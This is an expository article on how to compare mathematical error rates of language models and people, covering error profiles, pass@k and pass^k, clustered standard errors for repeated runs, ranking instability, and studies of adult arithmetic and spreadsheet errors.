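# Comparing the Error Rates of Language Models with Those of Mathematicians and Students

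## What an error rate means for a person and for a model

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make mistakes in mathematics, as do students, accountants and professional mathematicians. Writers often judge one group by the error rate of the other. An error rate is the share of steps, answers or published papers that are wrong. It depends on which of these units is counted and on how people look for errors, since errors that nobody finds are not counted. Some people make the comparison to learn whether a model can take over a task that a person now does. Others want to know whether the mistakes prove that a model does not understand mathematics at all.

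### Whether mistakes disprove understanding

Sceptics point out that a model can solve one version of a problem and fail on another with the same structure, and they conclude that it has only learned which words go together. The usual reply is that the same reasoning would count against people, who also get simple sums wrong and make things up. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* presents an academic version of this reply, arguing that critics examine the machine's score closely and the human score hardly at all. It calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence.

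The sceptic's argument therefore needs a premise about people, which Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios, each with two possible completions. People picked the right one 71% of the time. They did well when a pot of soup was on the stove and Ali turned the stove on (the soup gets warmer), but often failed when the soup was on the table (it gets colder). Models also did worse after this change. Inattention poorly explains the human errors, because people in a second group of 70 tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same question again, and even defended them. Studdiford and Lupyan also cite an older finding that people who can state the rule for even numbers often mistake 798 for an odd number.

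This weakens arguments from error alone more than it weakens arguments about the *kind* of error, such as the one in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). An exam contains a tiny fraction of the possible questions, but it works for people because they misunderstand things in few and regular ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A handful of well-chosen questions can therefore catch all such misunderstandings. If models can misunderstand in ways that no person does, passing those questions is much weaker evidence that they understand.

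Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology and then to use them. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When the definition was right, the models still failed 40% of the time at producing an example of the concept and 40% of the time at editing one. The reported failure rate for classifying examples is 55%, but on a scale where 100% means random guessing, so the models got roughly 28% of those yes-or-no judgements wrong. Much stronger models have since replaced these seven, so the rates are out of date, but the argument does not depend on them. The argument is weakest on the human side, because the framework simply defines a person who passes the key questions as someone who can use the concept. The people who know the rule and miss 798 do not fit that definition very well.

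*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes the middle position that models have substantial working understanding in bounded domains but lack the embodiment and continuous learning behind human understanding. Counting mistakes cannot settle whether this position is right, but it can settle narrower questions if we keep them separate.

### What "as reliable as a human" can mean

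Saying that a model errs like a person can mean that its answers are wrong as often as a person's, that they are wrong in the same places, or that others can foresee and catch its errors equally well. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, reserve "human-level" for equal accuracy and "human-like" for a similar error profile (the pattern of mistakes across kinds of question and error). A model could match people's score in mathematics by very different methods and so be human-level without being human-like.

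The evidence is mixed on whether people and models get the same items wrong. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports results on 160 puzzles that involve finding the most likely explanation of some facts. Largely the same puzzles were hard for people and models. People scored 84.6% on the puzzles that at least three quarters of the models got right, and 48.7% on those that at least three quarters got wrong.

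Models and people tended to make different errors on a classic card puzzle. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the player must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The right choice is D and 7, but most people choose D and 3, and in earlier research even academic mathematicians scored below 50% on the abstract version. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) ran the puzzle in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. The larger models beat the human participants, and their wrong answers more often included the irrelevant F, though this depended somewhat on the scoring method. As models become more accurate, their errors may even become less like people's. In Studdiford and Lupyan's study, the model whose errors best matched people's scored only 61%, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90%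 and 87% and resembled people less.

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that society has long experience with catching human errors. People err at the edge of their knowledge and when they are tired, and they often admit ignorance. Double-entry bookkeeping and appeal courts exist to deal with their mistakes. Models, they argue, make errors at seemingly random points and with full confidence. The puzzle results above suggest that "random" is too strong, at least for reasoning problems. Unpredictable errors are still a practical worry, because accuracy cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They measured consistency and predictability separately in 15 models and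 found that these had improved much less than capability.

People are not especially good at catching human errors either. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) reviews research in which a software inspector working alone finds 40% to 60% of the errors in a program, and proofreaders catch only about 70% of misspellings that form another word. Panko puts the detection rate for errors in a spreadsheet's overall design near zero. A low measured error rate for people may therefore mean that they made few errors or that the checking was poor.

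### How the unit changes the rate

Panko's figures also show that the error rate depends heavily on the unit counted. People get 99.5% to 99.8% of mechanical actions such as keystrokes right, and 95% to 98% of sentences, lines of code or spreadsheet formulas. Adults' accuracy on simple calculations falls in much the same range as the latter. Yet almost all documents of appreciable length contain errors.

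If each step goes right with probability *p* and the steps are independent, all *n* steps go right with probability *p*ⁿ. A person who gets 1% of steps wrong would therefore complete a 50-step calculation correctly with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, and fail about 39% of the time. At 100 steps, they would fail about 63% of the time.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the length of task at which the chance of success falls to *s*. That length is ln *s* / ln *p* steps, where *p* is the accuracy per step. For an even chance of success, it is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point, barely visible on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

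All this assumes that the error rate stays constant, that one error does not affect the next and that nobody corrects anything. People and models both break these assumptions. Sinha and colleagues planted errors among a model's earlier answers and found that the model then made more errors, although models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect. People go back and check their work. Panko describes a 1984 study by Allwood in which students solving mathematical problems corrected many of their errors as they worked, sometimes by checking when they did not suspect a mistake.

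The simple formula can be far off for a long mechanical procedure. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard method of scrambling a text into a fixed-length code, in 196 steps that each depend on the one before. If the model got each step right 99% of the time, the formula would predict success in about 14% of runs. On one hosting service, the model got 21 of 34 completed runs right, or 62%. But another 71 runs never produced an answer, some because the researchers stopped them, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 20%. The failures were also not independent, since seven of the long runs skipped exactly the same eight rounds of the procedure.

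### Slips, systematic mistakes and repeated runs

Slips and systematic mistakes need different remedies. A slip is a one-off failure to carry out a procedure that the person or model can carry out. Panko's paper appears to contain one. In the text, C is defined as the error rate per formula and Cᴺ is given as the chance of an error somewhere in the spreadsheet, but the table beside it correctly uses 1 − (accuracy)ᴺ. A systematic mistake is a wrong procedure or belief that produces the same kind of error each time it applies, like the misremembered haiku. Rechecking the work often removes a slip, but it doesn't help someone who believes the wrong rule.

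A single wrong answer does not reveal which of the two it is, so one has to ask again. With a person this is awkward, because people remember the question. A model can start afresh each time. A run is one independent answer that a model generates to a question, and researchers can collect as many as they will pay for. They summarise them in two ways:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs is correct. If the model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, all *k* runs fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.
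- pass^k is the probability that all *k* runs are correct, so pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

For a whole test, one averages over the questions, and these averages can distinguish models with the same error rate. For example, suppose that model A has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, while model B always answers the same 80% of the questions correctly and always misses the rest. Both have an expected error rate of 20%.

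| | Error rate on one run | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (slips everywhere) | 20% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Model B (systematic mistakes) | 20% | 80% | 80% |

Which model is better depends on the use. Pass@k suits work where something can pick the correct answer out of the *k*, such as automatic tests for code or a proof checker, which is a program that verifies every step of a formally written mathematical proof. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for jobs like customer service, where each customer needs the right outcome the first time. Many papers give neither measure. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) observes that papers often report only the single-run score, and too often estimate it from one run. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a model with no successes in the observed runs may still have a true probability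 of success above zero.

A person taking an exam normally gives one answer per question, so a human score is comparable to a model's pass@1. Comparing it with pass@k gives the model extra attempts.

### Performance, competence and fair conditions

A human baseline is the score of a described group of people on the same questions, used as a reference for a model. The description of the group matters as much as the score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model. Actual practice falls far short of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests of image understanding, of which only 49 give a human baseline and just one of those states a time limit.

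*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) discusses why conditions matter so much. It borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a support. They drop toys because they lack motor control, so the dropping is not evidence about what they expect of falling objects.

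Firestone advises equalising such constraints, either by giving machines human limits or by making people work under a machine's. When researchers fed image classifiers pictures filtered through a simulated retina, the doctored pictures that still fooled the classifiers began to fool people too. When people had to choose from the short list of labels that a classifier must use, their answers matched its odd ones more often than chance would predict. Where the same test suits only one party, each should get its own version, much as experimenters reward rats with water and adults with money.

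Andrew Lampinen, of the card-puzzle study, found a mismatch of this kind in research on language, as described in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024). An earlier experiment had found people better than models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses, but the people had received the usual instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. In mathematics, a student who can't solve a problem mentally may solve it at once on paper, and a model that must answer immediately is in a similar position to the student without paper.

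The danger is that every failure gets an excuse. Models that could solve puzzles about letter sequences did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics took this as a failure of reasoning by analogy, while defenders blamed the counting that the shuffled version requires. Firestone proposes handling such disputes by removing the supposed obstacle and testing again, and the result can go against the defence. Chimpanzees cannot form English sounds, so researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language instead, but it still did not acquire the grammar. Competence is also of limited value to someone who relies on a model's answers, because that person gets the model's performance. For them, the fair test is the one that resembles actual use.

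The cases below range from repeated testing and everyday arithmetic to exams, published proofs and AI-written manuscripts. For each, we check whether the people and the models faced comparable questions under comparable conditions, and how the errors were found. We need to know both to tell whether the numbers show how often answers are wrong, where they go wrong, or whether someone could have caught the errors.

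## Repeated runs of a model and repeated answers from people

Suppose that 30 students take a 50-question mathematics exam and a researcher gives the same exam to one model 30 times. Each set of 1,500 answers gives an average score, and the two averages would look alike in a table, but the scores vary for different reasons. The spread of the students' scores shows how much students differ. The model's 30 runs are more like one student taking the exam 30 times and forgetting everything in between. The spread of their scores shows how much that model's answers vary by chance, and is very little evidence about any other model.

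### Four sources of variation

A test score can vary for at least four reasons. The questions might be easier or harder, different people might take the test, or the same people might be more alert on another occasion. The fourth reason applies to models, which usually pick each next word partly at random, so a second run can give a different answer even if nothing else changes. A study can separate two of these sources of variation only if it varies one while holding the other fixed. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, lists deciding which sources a study design can identify as one of the skills it teaches.

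| Design | What it can separate | What stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one run per question | Nothing | Hard questions and unlucky runs |
| One model, many runs per question | Questions and runs | This model's general ability and its version on that day |
| Many people, one sitting | Questions and people | A person's slips and systematic mistakes on particular questions |
| The same people, two sittings | Passing and lasting errors, roughly | Forgetting, learning and memory of the first answer |

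Nearly every school exam is taken by many people, but only once by each, so the results cannot separate slips from systematic mistakes. If people took the same exam again, their memory of the first attempt could affect their answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to medicine, where a doctor cannot undo a treatment to see how the same patient would have responded a second time. Models avoid this problem because they start each run with no memory of earlier ones.

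Researchers can also remove most of the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this just to get steadier scores. A model might answer one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so it gets the first question right and the second wrong on every run, and extra runs can no longer average out the error. In Miller's example, where the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

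A model's results can also depend on when it is tested, because companies update and withdraw models. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight open models on working out the structure of prompts, a task outside mathematics. Within ten weeks, four of the eight services were no longer available, so nobody can now repeat the study as specified.

### What happens when people answer twice

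Researchers sometimes put the same question to people twice and accept the flaw that people may remember their first answers. The retest of 70 people on everyday scenarios, described earlier, took place within a single session. Someone who guessed wrong between the two options and then guessed again would be right about half the time on the second attempt. Studdiford and Lupyan report a correlation of 0.60 between people's accuracy on the first and second showings. They also report that a first error made a second one 3.84 times as likely (95% confidence interval 2.92 to 5.07), though this ratio probably refers to odds.

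According to the description of these figures, questions were repeated only if the first answer was wrong, so the comparison group for the ratio is unclear. People may also have remembered and repeated their first answer.

A longer gap between tests weakens people's memory of their answers but gives them time to change their minds. In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict particular people's opinions on health care, surveillance and housing rules. To estimate the best achievable accuracy, they asked participants the same questions again after 14 days. Of the 54 participants, 18 completed the retest, and Li and colleagues kept the 13 whose demographic details were consistent. On questions about their current beliefs, these 13 people matched their earlier answers 84.84% of the time (95% confidence interval 80.00% to 89.68%). GPT-4o predicted people's answers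 with 74.66% accuracy, plus or minus 0.24.

The human interval reflects differences among the 13 people and shows how far the average might move if 13 others had taken part. The model's margin is a standard deviation over five runs on the same participants' data, so it shows only how much GPT-4o's score changes when it answers again. Comparing the two margins directly makes the model's accuracy look about twenty times more certain than the people's, although a new group of participants could change both scores. Li and colleagues therefore also resampled the participants. The gap between people and models remained, but the intervals of closely ranked models overlapped. The 15% disagreement is not an error rate, because a person who changes an opinion in two weeks has not made a mistake.

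Treating the spread of a model's runs as the spread among people is just as misleading. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 258 experiments on commonsense reasoning from 100 published papers and ran 50 models ten times on each item. Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves. For each item, the study compared the variability among a model's runs with that among human participants. GPT-5.2 reproduced 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%. Thirty runs of Claude Opus would therefore be much closer to one person's answer repeated 30 times than to answers from 30 people.

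Part of this shortfall is unsurprising, because human variability includes lasting differences between people, and runs of a single model have no equivalent. A like-for-like comparison would need one person to answer the same item afresh many times, which is impossible because people remember their earlier answers. More runs would not close the gap either. When Wu and colleagues raised the number of runs for one version of Gemma 4 from 5 to 50, its fit to people's average judgements stayed at 0.48 or 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

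Gemini 3.1 Pro came much closer to the spread of human answers when Wu and colleagues prompted it to estimate how a group of people would answer than when they collected repeated runs. On text experiments, the median mismatch with the human distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11 for the direct estimates and 0.29 for the repeated runs.

Testing 30 different models instead of running one model 30 times introduces some real differences, but probably fewer than there are among 30 students. Studdiford and Lupyan found that certain errors recurred across the models they tested. Wang suspects that models behave alike because companies train them on similar data by similar methods.

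A model can be too consistent to simulate people well. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) compare how often models and people repeat their answers to a survey question, and they count it as a fault if a model repeats itself either more or less often than people do. They tested nine models and found that models often answered too consistently. In mathematics, however, giving the correct answer every time is not a fault.

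None of these studies of people used mathematical tasks. They show that human errors and opinions persist to a measurable degree, but not how often a student who gets a fraction problem wrong one day would get it wrong again the next.

### How 1,000 answers can count as 95

Suppose a model answers 50 questions 20 times each and gets 6% of the 1,000 answers wrong. Its error rate on all questions of this kind may be somewhat higher or lower. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance difference. For *n* independent answers with error rate *p*, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.06 × 0.94/1000), or about 0.75 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 4.5% to 7.5%. A class that gets 10% of its answers wrong on average seems clearly worse than the model.

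However, the 1,000 answers are not independent. A question that misleads the model in one run will probably mislead it in most of the 20 runs. For this reason, Miller warns against pooling repeated answers and recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the similarity between answers to the same question.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a simple way to calculate the effect. Let *N* be the number of questions and *R* the number of runs per question. The variance of a single answer, *p*(1 − *p*), has two parts. One part, *B*, exists because some questions are harder for the model than others. The other part, *W*, exists because runs on the same question differ. More runs average out *W* but leave *B* alone:

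variance of the score = (*B* + *W*/*R*) / *N*

The within-question correlation is *ρ* = *B*/(*B* + *W*). It is 0 if the model is equally likely to fail every question, and 1 if it always passes or always fails each one. Putting *ρ* into the formula gives

variance of the score = *p*(1 − *p*)/(*NR*) × (1 + (*R* − 1)*ρ*)

The first factor is the variance for independent answers, and the second, the design effect, corrects for correlation. With 20 runs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 1,000 answers then carry as much information as about 95 independent ones (1,000/10.5). The standard error rises to about 2.4 points, and the interval now runs from about 1.2% to 10.8%. This includes the class's 10%, even if we ignore any uncertainty about the class.

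A correlation as high as 0.5 is realistic. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times per problem with each of two prompts, and found a median correlation of 0.744, which would make the standard error in the example 2.9 points. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. *Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between 0.48 and 0.86 on mathematics problems, depending on the model, the language and the prompt.

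More runs on the same 50 questions would hardly help, since the standard error would still be just under 2.4 points even with unlimited runs. Asking 100 questions ten times each also takes 1,000 answers, but it would lower the standard error to about 1.8. Zhou and colleagues estimate that, compared with a single run, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for their median model and by 23% for the model that varied most. Those figures come from a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and a higher one could leave more variation between runs for repetition to average out.

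All of this assumes that the aim is to learn about other questions of the same kind. Sometimes only the questions on the test matter, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions. In that case *B* is no longer a source of uncertainty, and the standard error in the worked example falls to about 0.5 points, which is less than the figure for 1,000 independent answers. The model does make fewer errors than this class on these 50 questions, but the data don't show whether it would also do so on the next 50. In Zhou and colleagues' results, intervals that treated all runs as independent were about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set.

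Clusters also arise when questions are related. Miller's example is MGSM, a test of 250 school mathematics problems in several languages, for a total of 2,500 items. The standard error of an Anthropic model's score was 0.86 points when Miller treated the items as independent and 1.62 points after clustering the translations of each problem. The same reasoning applies to reworded versions of the same prompt, such as those in Humanity's First Exam, a test of questions that people find easy.

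### The same error rate from different mistakes

The within-question correlation measures the difference between the earlier models A and B, which had the same error rate but made different kinds of mistakes. Suppose two models each have a 10% error rate on 50 questions. The first always fails the same five, so its correlation is 1 and its average pass^4 is 45/50, or 90%. The second fails each question a tenth of the time, so its correlation is 0 and its average pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

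Either model would get about five questions wrong in a single run. On a second run, the first model would miss the same five questions, whereas the second would repeat an error on the same question only about once, on average, in every two such pairs of runs. A class's average error rate of 10% could come from either pattern or a mixture of the two, and the marks from one sitting would look the same.

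The two models also differ in how precisely their results estimate the error rate on new questions. With 20 runs per question, the standard error is about 0.95 points for the model with random errors. It is 4.2 points for the model that always fails the same five questions, because its 1,000 answers contain no more information than the 50 from a single run.

If a model makes no errors, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would imply that the model is infallible. A better measure of uncertainty is the highest error rate that could still plausibly produce a perfect record. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 independent correct answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the usual 95% upper bound after 300 flawless answers is an error rate of about 1%. After *n* flawless answers, the bound is about 3/*n*. A perfect score on a 50-question exam, by a student or a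 model, is therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly 6% on questions of that kind.

This bound also assumes that the answers are independent. Suppose the 300 answers came from 15 questions with 20 runs each. With a within-question correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to only about 29 independent answers, and the bound would rise to roughly 10%. An evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a perfect record, because it has no errors that could cluster within questions. The evaluator has to take a value from similar tests or use the budget for more questions.

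### Why both sides should answer the same questions

If a class gets 10% wrong on last year's exam and a model gets 6% wrong on this year's, this year's exam may have been easier. Giving both the same questions removes that explanation. It also makes the comparison more precise, because a researcher can take the difference in error rates on each question. A hard question raises both rates, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference.

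To see how much this can matter, return to the model with a 6% error rate and a standard error of 2.4 points. Assume that the choice of questions gives the class's 10% the same standard error. If the two sides took different exams, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.4 points, and a gap of 4 points would mean little. If they answered the same questions and their error rates had a correlation of 0.5 across questions, it would fall to 2.4 points. At a correlation of 0.8 it would be 1.5 points, and the gap would be fairly convincing. In general, when both sides have the same variance, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by one minus the correlation. (Miller's own illustration uses a correlation of 0.5 and gives a reduction of a third, but the formula in the same paper gives a half. Papers on statistics contain slips too.)

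The benefit depends on whether the same questions are hard for both people and models. They often struggle with the same puzzles, but they made different errors on the card puzzle discussed earlier, so we can't assume a high correlation without measuring it.

Pairing also doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which people were tested. Suppose that students' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. The average of 30 students then has a standard error of about 2.2 points as an estimate for students in general. Combined with the 1.5 points in the most favourable case above, this gives a standard error of about 2.7 points, and the 4-point gap is again unconvincing. Testing more students would reduce this uncertainty, but running the model another thousand times would not.

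When two models are compared, pairing their results by question makes repeated runs far more useful. Wang compared many pairs of models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The uncertainty from the choice of questions was typically less than half the uncertainty from run-to-run variation, because models of similar ability tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Repeated runs barely narrow the interval around one model's score, because most of that uncertainty comes from differences in question difficulty. Those differences largely cancel in the difference between two similar models' scores, leaving mostly the randomness of the runs.

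On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison of two typical models with one answer per question can detect a gap of about 11 points. Pairing and averaging over runs reduce the detectable gap to 2 to 4 points.

### Rankings from a single run

Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-4, 105 mathematics problems from areas such as algebra, geometry and probability. The models worked in Spanish or English, with or without a request to reason step by step, and answered each problem three times in each condition. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the ranking from one run put at least one pair of models in a different order from the ranking based on all three runs. This result is the source of the often-repeated claim that 83% of rankings based on a single run per model are unstable.

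The figure is less alarming than it sounds because eight models form 28 pairs, and a single reversal was enough for a ranking to count as unstable. Some of the models also had very similar scores. Grok-4 scored 79.7% and o3-mini 77.5%, and the main statistical analysis found no significant difference between them. Using three runs instead of one did not change which models differed significantly from Grok-4. One run was therefore enough to show the large differences, but the order of models with similar scores depended partly on chance. Adding a second run removed about five sixths of the reversals.

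Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues understate the uncertainty in Grok-4's result. Their interval, 74.9% to 83.8%, is what one gets by treating 315 answers to 105 problems as independent. But they report a correlation of about 0.77 or more between Grok-4's answers to the same problem in most conditions, so an interval for new problems should be around 1.6 times as wide. Their main comparison of the models avoids this mistake because it allows for differences between problems.

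Studies outside mathematics show the same weakness in rankings. In Zhou and colleagues' programming test, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models were too close to separate, including all of the top three, even though each model had answered every problem five times. Sarkar ranked eight models by how reproducible their answers were, then repeatedly redrew the set of prompts and recalculated the ranking. The worst model kept its place in 99% of the redrawn rankings, but each of the top two kept its place in only 68%. Only the middle of the ranking was less stable than the top, which is the part readers usually consult to find the best model.

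A single run can also fail to show that a model sometimes doesn't complete the task. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, asked 12 models to extract information such as topic and difficulty from a 60-question medical exam, three times each. GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made no errors in the runs they completed. But GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 each failed to complete one of their three runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash failed to complete two. For example, one model refused to read the file, and a system limit cut another off. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single test would have ranked these models among the best, but this holds only if that run succeeded. A failed run would have put the same model at the bottom.

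A correction for repeated questions does not account for this problem, because the errors cluster by run. When a run fails, all 60 answers are missing. Three runs provide three observations for estimating how often runs fail, however many questions the exam contains.

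## Everyday arithmetic by adults

The retests described above used opinions and everyday scenarios rather than mathematics. There is much more evidence about simple sums, including how often people get them wrong, which wrong answers they give and how many of their errors they catch.

### A timed arithmetic game

Zimmerman, Shalom and colleagues analysed data from Moravec, an Android game that trains mental arithmetic, in *Arithmetic on Your Phone* (2016). Within two weeks of the game's release, 513 people had solved more than 90,000 problems, about ten times as many as in earlier experiments. The problems ranged from adding two single-digit numbers to squaring four-digit numbers.

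Players typed their answers under a time limit, and correct answers that came too late did not count. Each level had 20 problems, and a player needed 15 correct answers to move on. Some wrong answers were probably typing errors rather than miscalculations.

The players were also unrepresentative of adults in general. The researchers announced the game in three Facebook posts, one of them in a popular-science group. Among the players who gave their details, the average age was 26 and the youngest was 12. Six players solved more than 2,000 problems each, and together they produced roughly an eighth of the data.

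For the single-digit problems, Zimmerman and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the error rate from the product of the two numbers. They used the product even for additions, because it predicts well how long people take. For two different numbers *a* and *b*, the lines are:

error rate for *a* + *b* = 1.6% + 0.071% × *ab*

error rate for *a* × *b* = 1.56% + 0.211% × *ab*

The product of the digits in 7 + 8 is 56, so the predicted error rate is 1.6 + 0.071 × 56, or about 5.6%. The predicted rate for 7 × 8 is 13.4%. For the easiest problems, the predicted rates are 2.0% for 2 + 3 and 2.8% for 2 × 3. Averaging the lines over all pairs of different digits from 2 to 9 gives 3.7% for addition and 7.8% for multiplication. All these rates come from fitted lines rather than observed frequencies, and a straight line may be too simple. A curve that flattens out fitted multiplication times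 better.

People are slower and less accurate at arithmetic when the numbers are larger, a pattern psychologists call the problem-size effect. The predicted time for a correct answer, including typing, is 2.2 seconds for 2 + 3 and 3.4 seconds for 7 + 8. Children show the effect too. In *Perceiving fingers in single-digit arithmetic problems*, Berteletti and Booth (2015) tested 39 children aged 8 to 13 on multiplication. The children were right 96.7% of the time when both numbers were 5 or less and 79% of the time when both were above 5. They only had to judge whether a displayed answer was correct, so they could have been right about half the time by guessing. They would probably have made more errors on the large problems if they had had to produce the answers.

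Size cannot be the whole explanation. In the phone game, 8 × 8 has a larger product than 7 × 8, but its predicted error rate is 6.7%, half that of 7 × 8. Players also answered multiplications with a 5 in them about a third of a second faster than expected for their size. Someone who worked out each product by repeated addition would have no obvious reason to find 8 × 8 easier than 7 × 8. The exceptions make more sense if people mostly remember the answers, and remember some better than others.

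### Why 3 × 6 becomes 24

The wrong answers also suggest that adults rely on memory. People who miss 3 × 6 are more likely to answer 24 or 12 than 19 or 17. Both 24 and 12 are in the six times table (4 × 6 and 2 × 6). Psychologists call these operand errors, because the answer would be right if one of the numbers being multiplied (the operands) were different. Kraut and Pixner write in *Language does arithmetic* (2022) that most multiplication errors are of this kind, even among highly proficient adults.

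The usual explanation is that people store multiplication facts in a network of associations. The question 7 × 4 activates the memory of 28, but it also partly activates the answers to neighbouring problems such as 7 × 3, 7 × 5, 6 × 4 and 8 × 4, and people sometimes recall one of those instead. Campbell and Graham, whose work Kraut and Pixner summarise, described learning the tables as gradually strengthening such associations. They found that second graders already made errors similar to adults', and that by fifth grade their pattern of errors matched the adult one.

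In the phone game, 43% of multiplication errors were the answer to a problem one step away in the table. Operand errors also include answers from further along the same table, so they could still make up a majority of the errors. Each problem has up to four neighbours one step away. For a fair comparison, Zimmerman and colleagues also counted answers that were off by 1 or 2, which is also four possibilities, and found that these were much rarer.

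The sound of the number words may also matter. In Spanish, "seis por cuatro es veinticuatro" rhymes, and players answered 6 × 4 faster than 4 × 6. They were also faster with the rhyming order of the three other products that rhyme in only one order, although one of the four differences was statistically weak. In all four rhyming orders, the second number is also the last digit of the answer, so the rhyme may not be the cause.

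Most operand errors are presumably slips, since an adult who answers 24 to 3 × 6 today will usually answer 18 tomorrow. Even so, someone who knows the multiplication tables can guess which wrong answers are likely. Students who have learned a wrong procedure also make predictable errors, but theirs come from a false belief. A regular pattern of errors is therefore not enough to show that a person or a model has misunderstood something.

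### From single sums to spreadsheets

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) draws on Panko's online compilation of human error studies. One entry in the compilation gives an error rate of about 1.5% for multiplying five-digit numbers. This figure has since been cited in arguments about whether language models are any worse than people.

The 1.5% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it measures. Multiplying two five-digit numbers on paper takes 25 single-digit multiplications, plus carrying and adding. At the phone game's average error rate of 7.8%, a person would get all 25 right only about 13% of the time. To get 1.5% of whole problems wrong, the person would need an error rate of about 0.06% per single-digit multiplication, less than a hundredth of the phone game's rate. The people may have had paper, plenty of time and a chance to check, or the 1.5%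 may refer to individual steps or to multiplying by a single digit. Each possibility would require a different comparison with a model.

The best-known figure in the 2016 paper, an error rate of 3.9% of cells, is easier to trace. It comes from 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. Many of those studies probably also appear in a table in *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000), which covers experiments dated 1987 to 2000. Of the 998 participants in that table, 838 were undergraduates and only about 60 were experienced developers. Some samples had only 9, 14 or 17 people.

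The cell error rates in the table range from 1% to 21%. The highest rate came from 14 experienced developers, while another 21 had a rate of 9.3%. In both experiments the researchers counted errors before the developers could correct them, and they counted only cells with formulas. At the low end, 17 business students with considerable experience got 1.1% of cells wrong on a deliberately simple task. An average of 3.9% is a reasonable summary of such experiments, but it does not describe any particular kind of person or work.

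On the simple task, the undergraduates got 2.2% of cells wrong, twice the rate of the experienced business students. Panko reports that experience made no significant difference, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. It is therefore weak evidence that experience does not help.

The spreadsheet program does the calculating, so the 3.9% is not a rate of miscalculation. Better arithmetic would have prevented hardly any of the errors in one experiment that Panko describes. Of those errors, 45% were errors of logic, such as a wrong formula, 31% were omissions, and 23% were mechanical errors, such as mistyping or pointing to the wrong cell.

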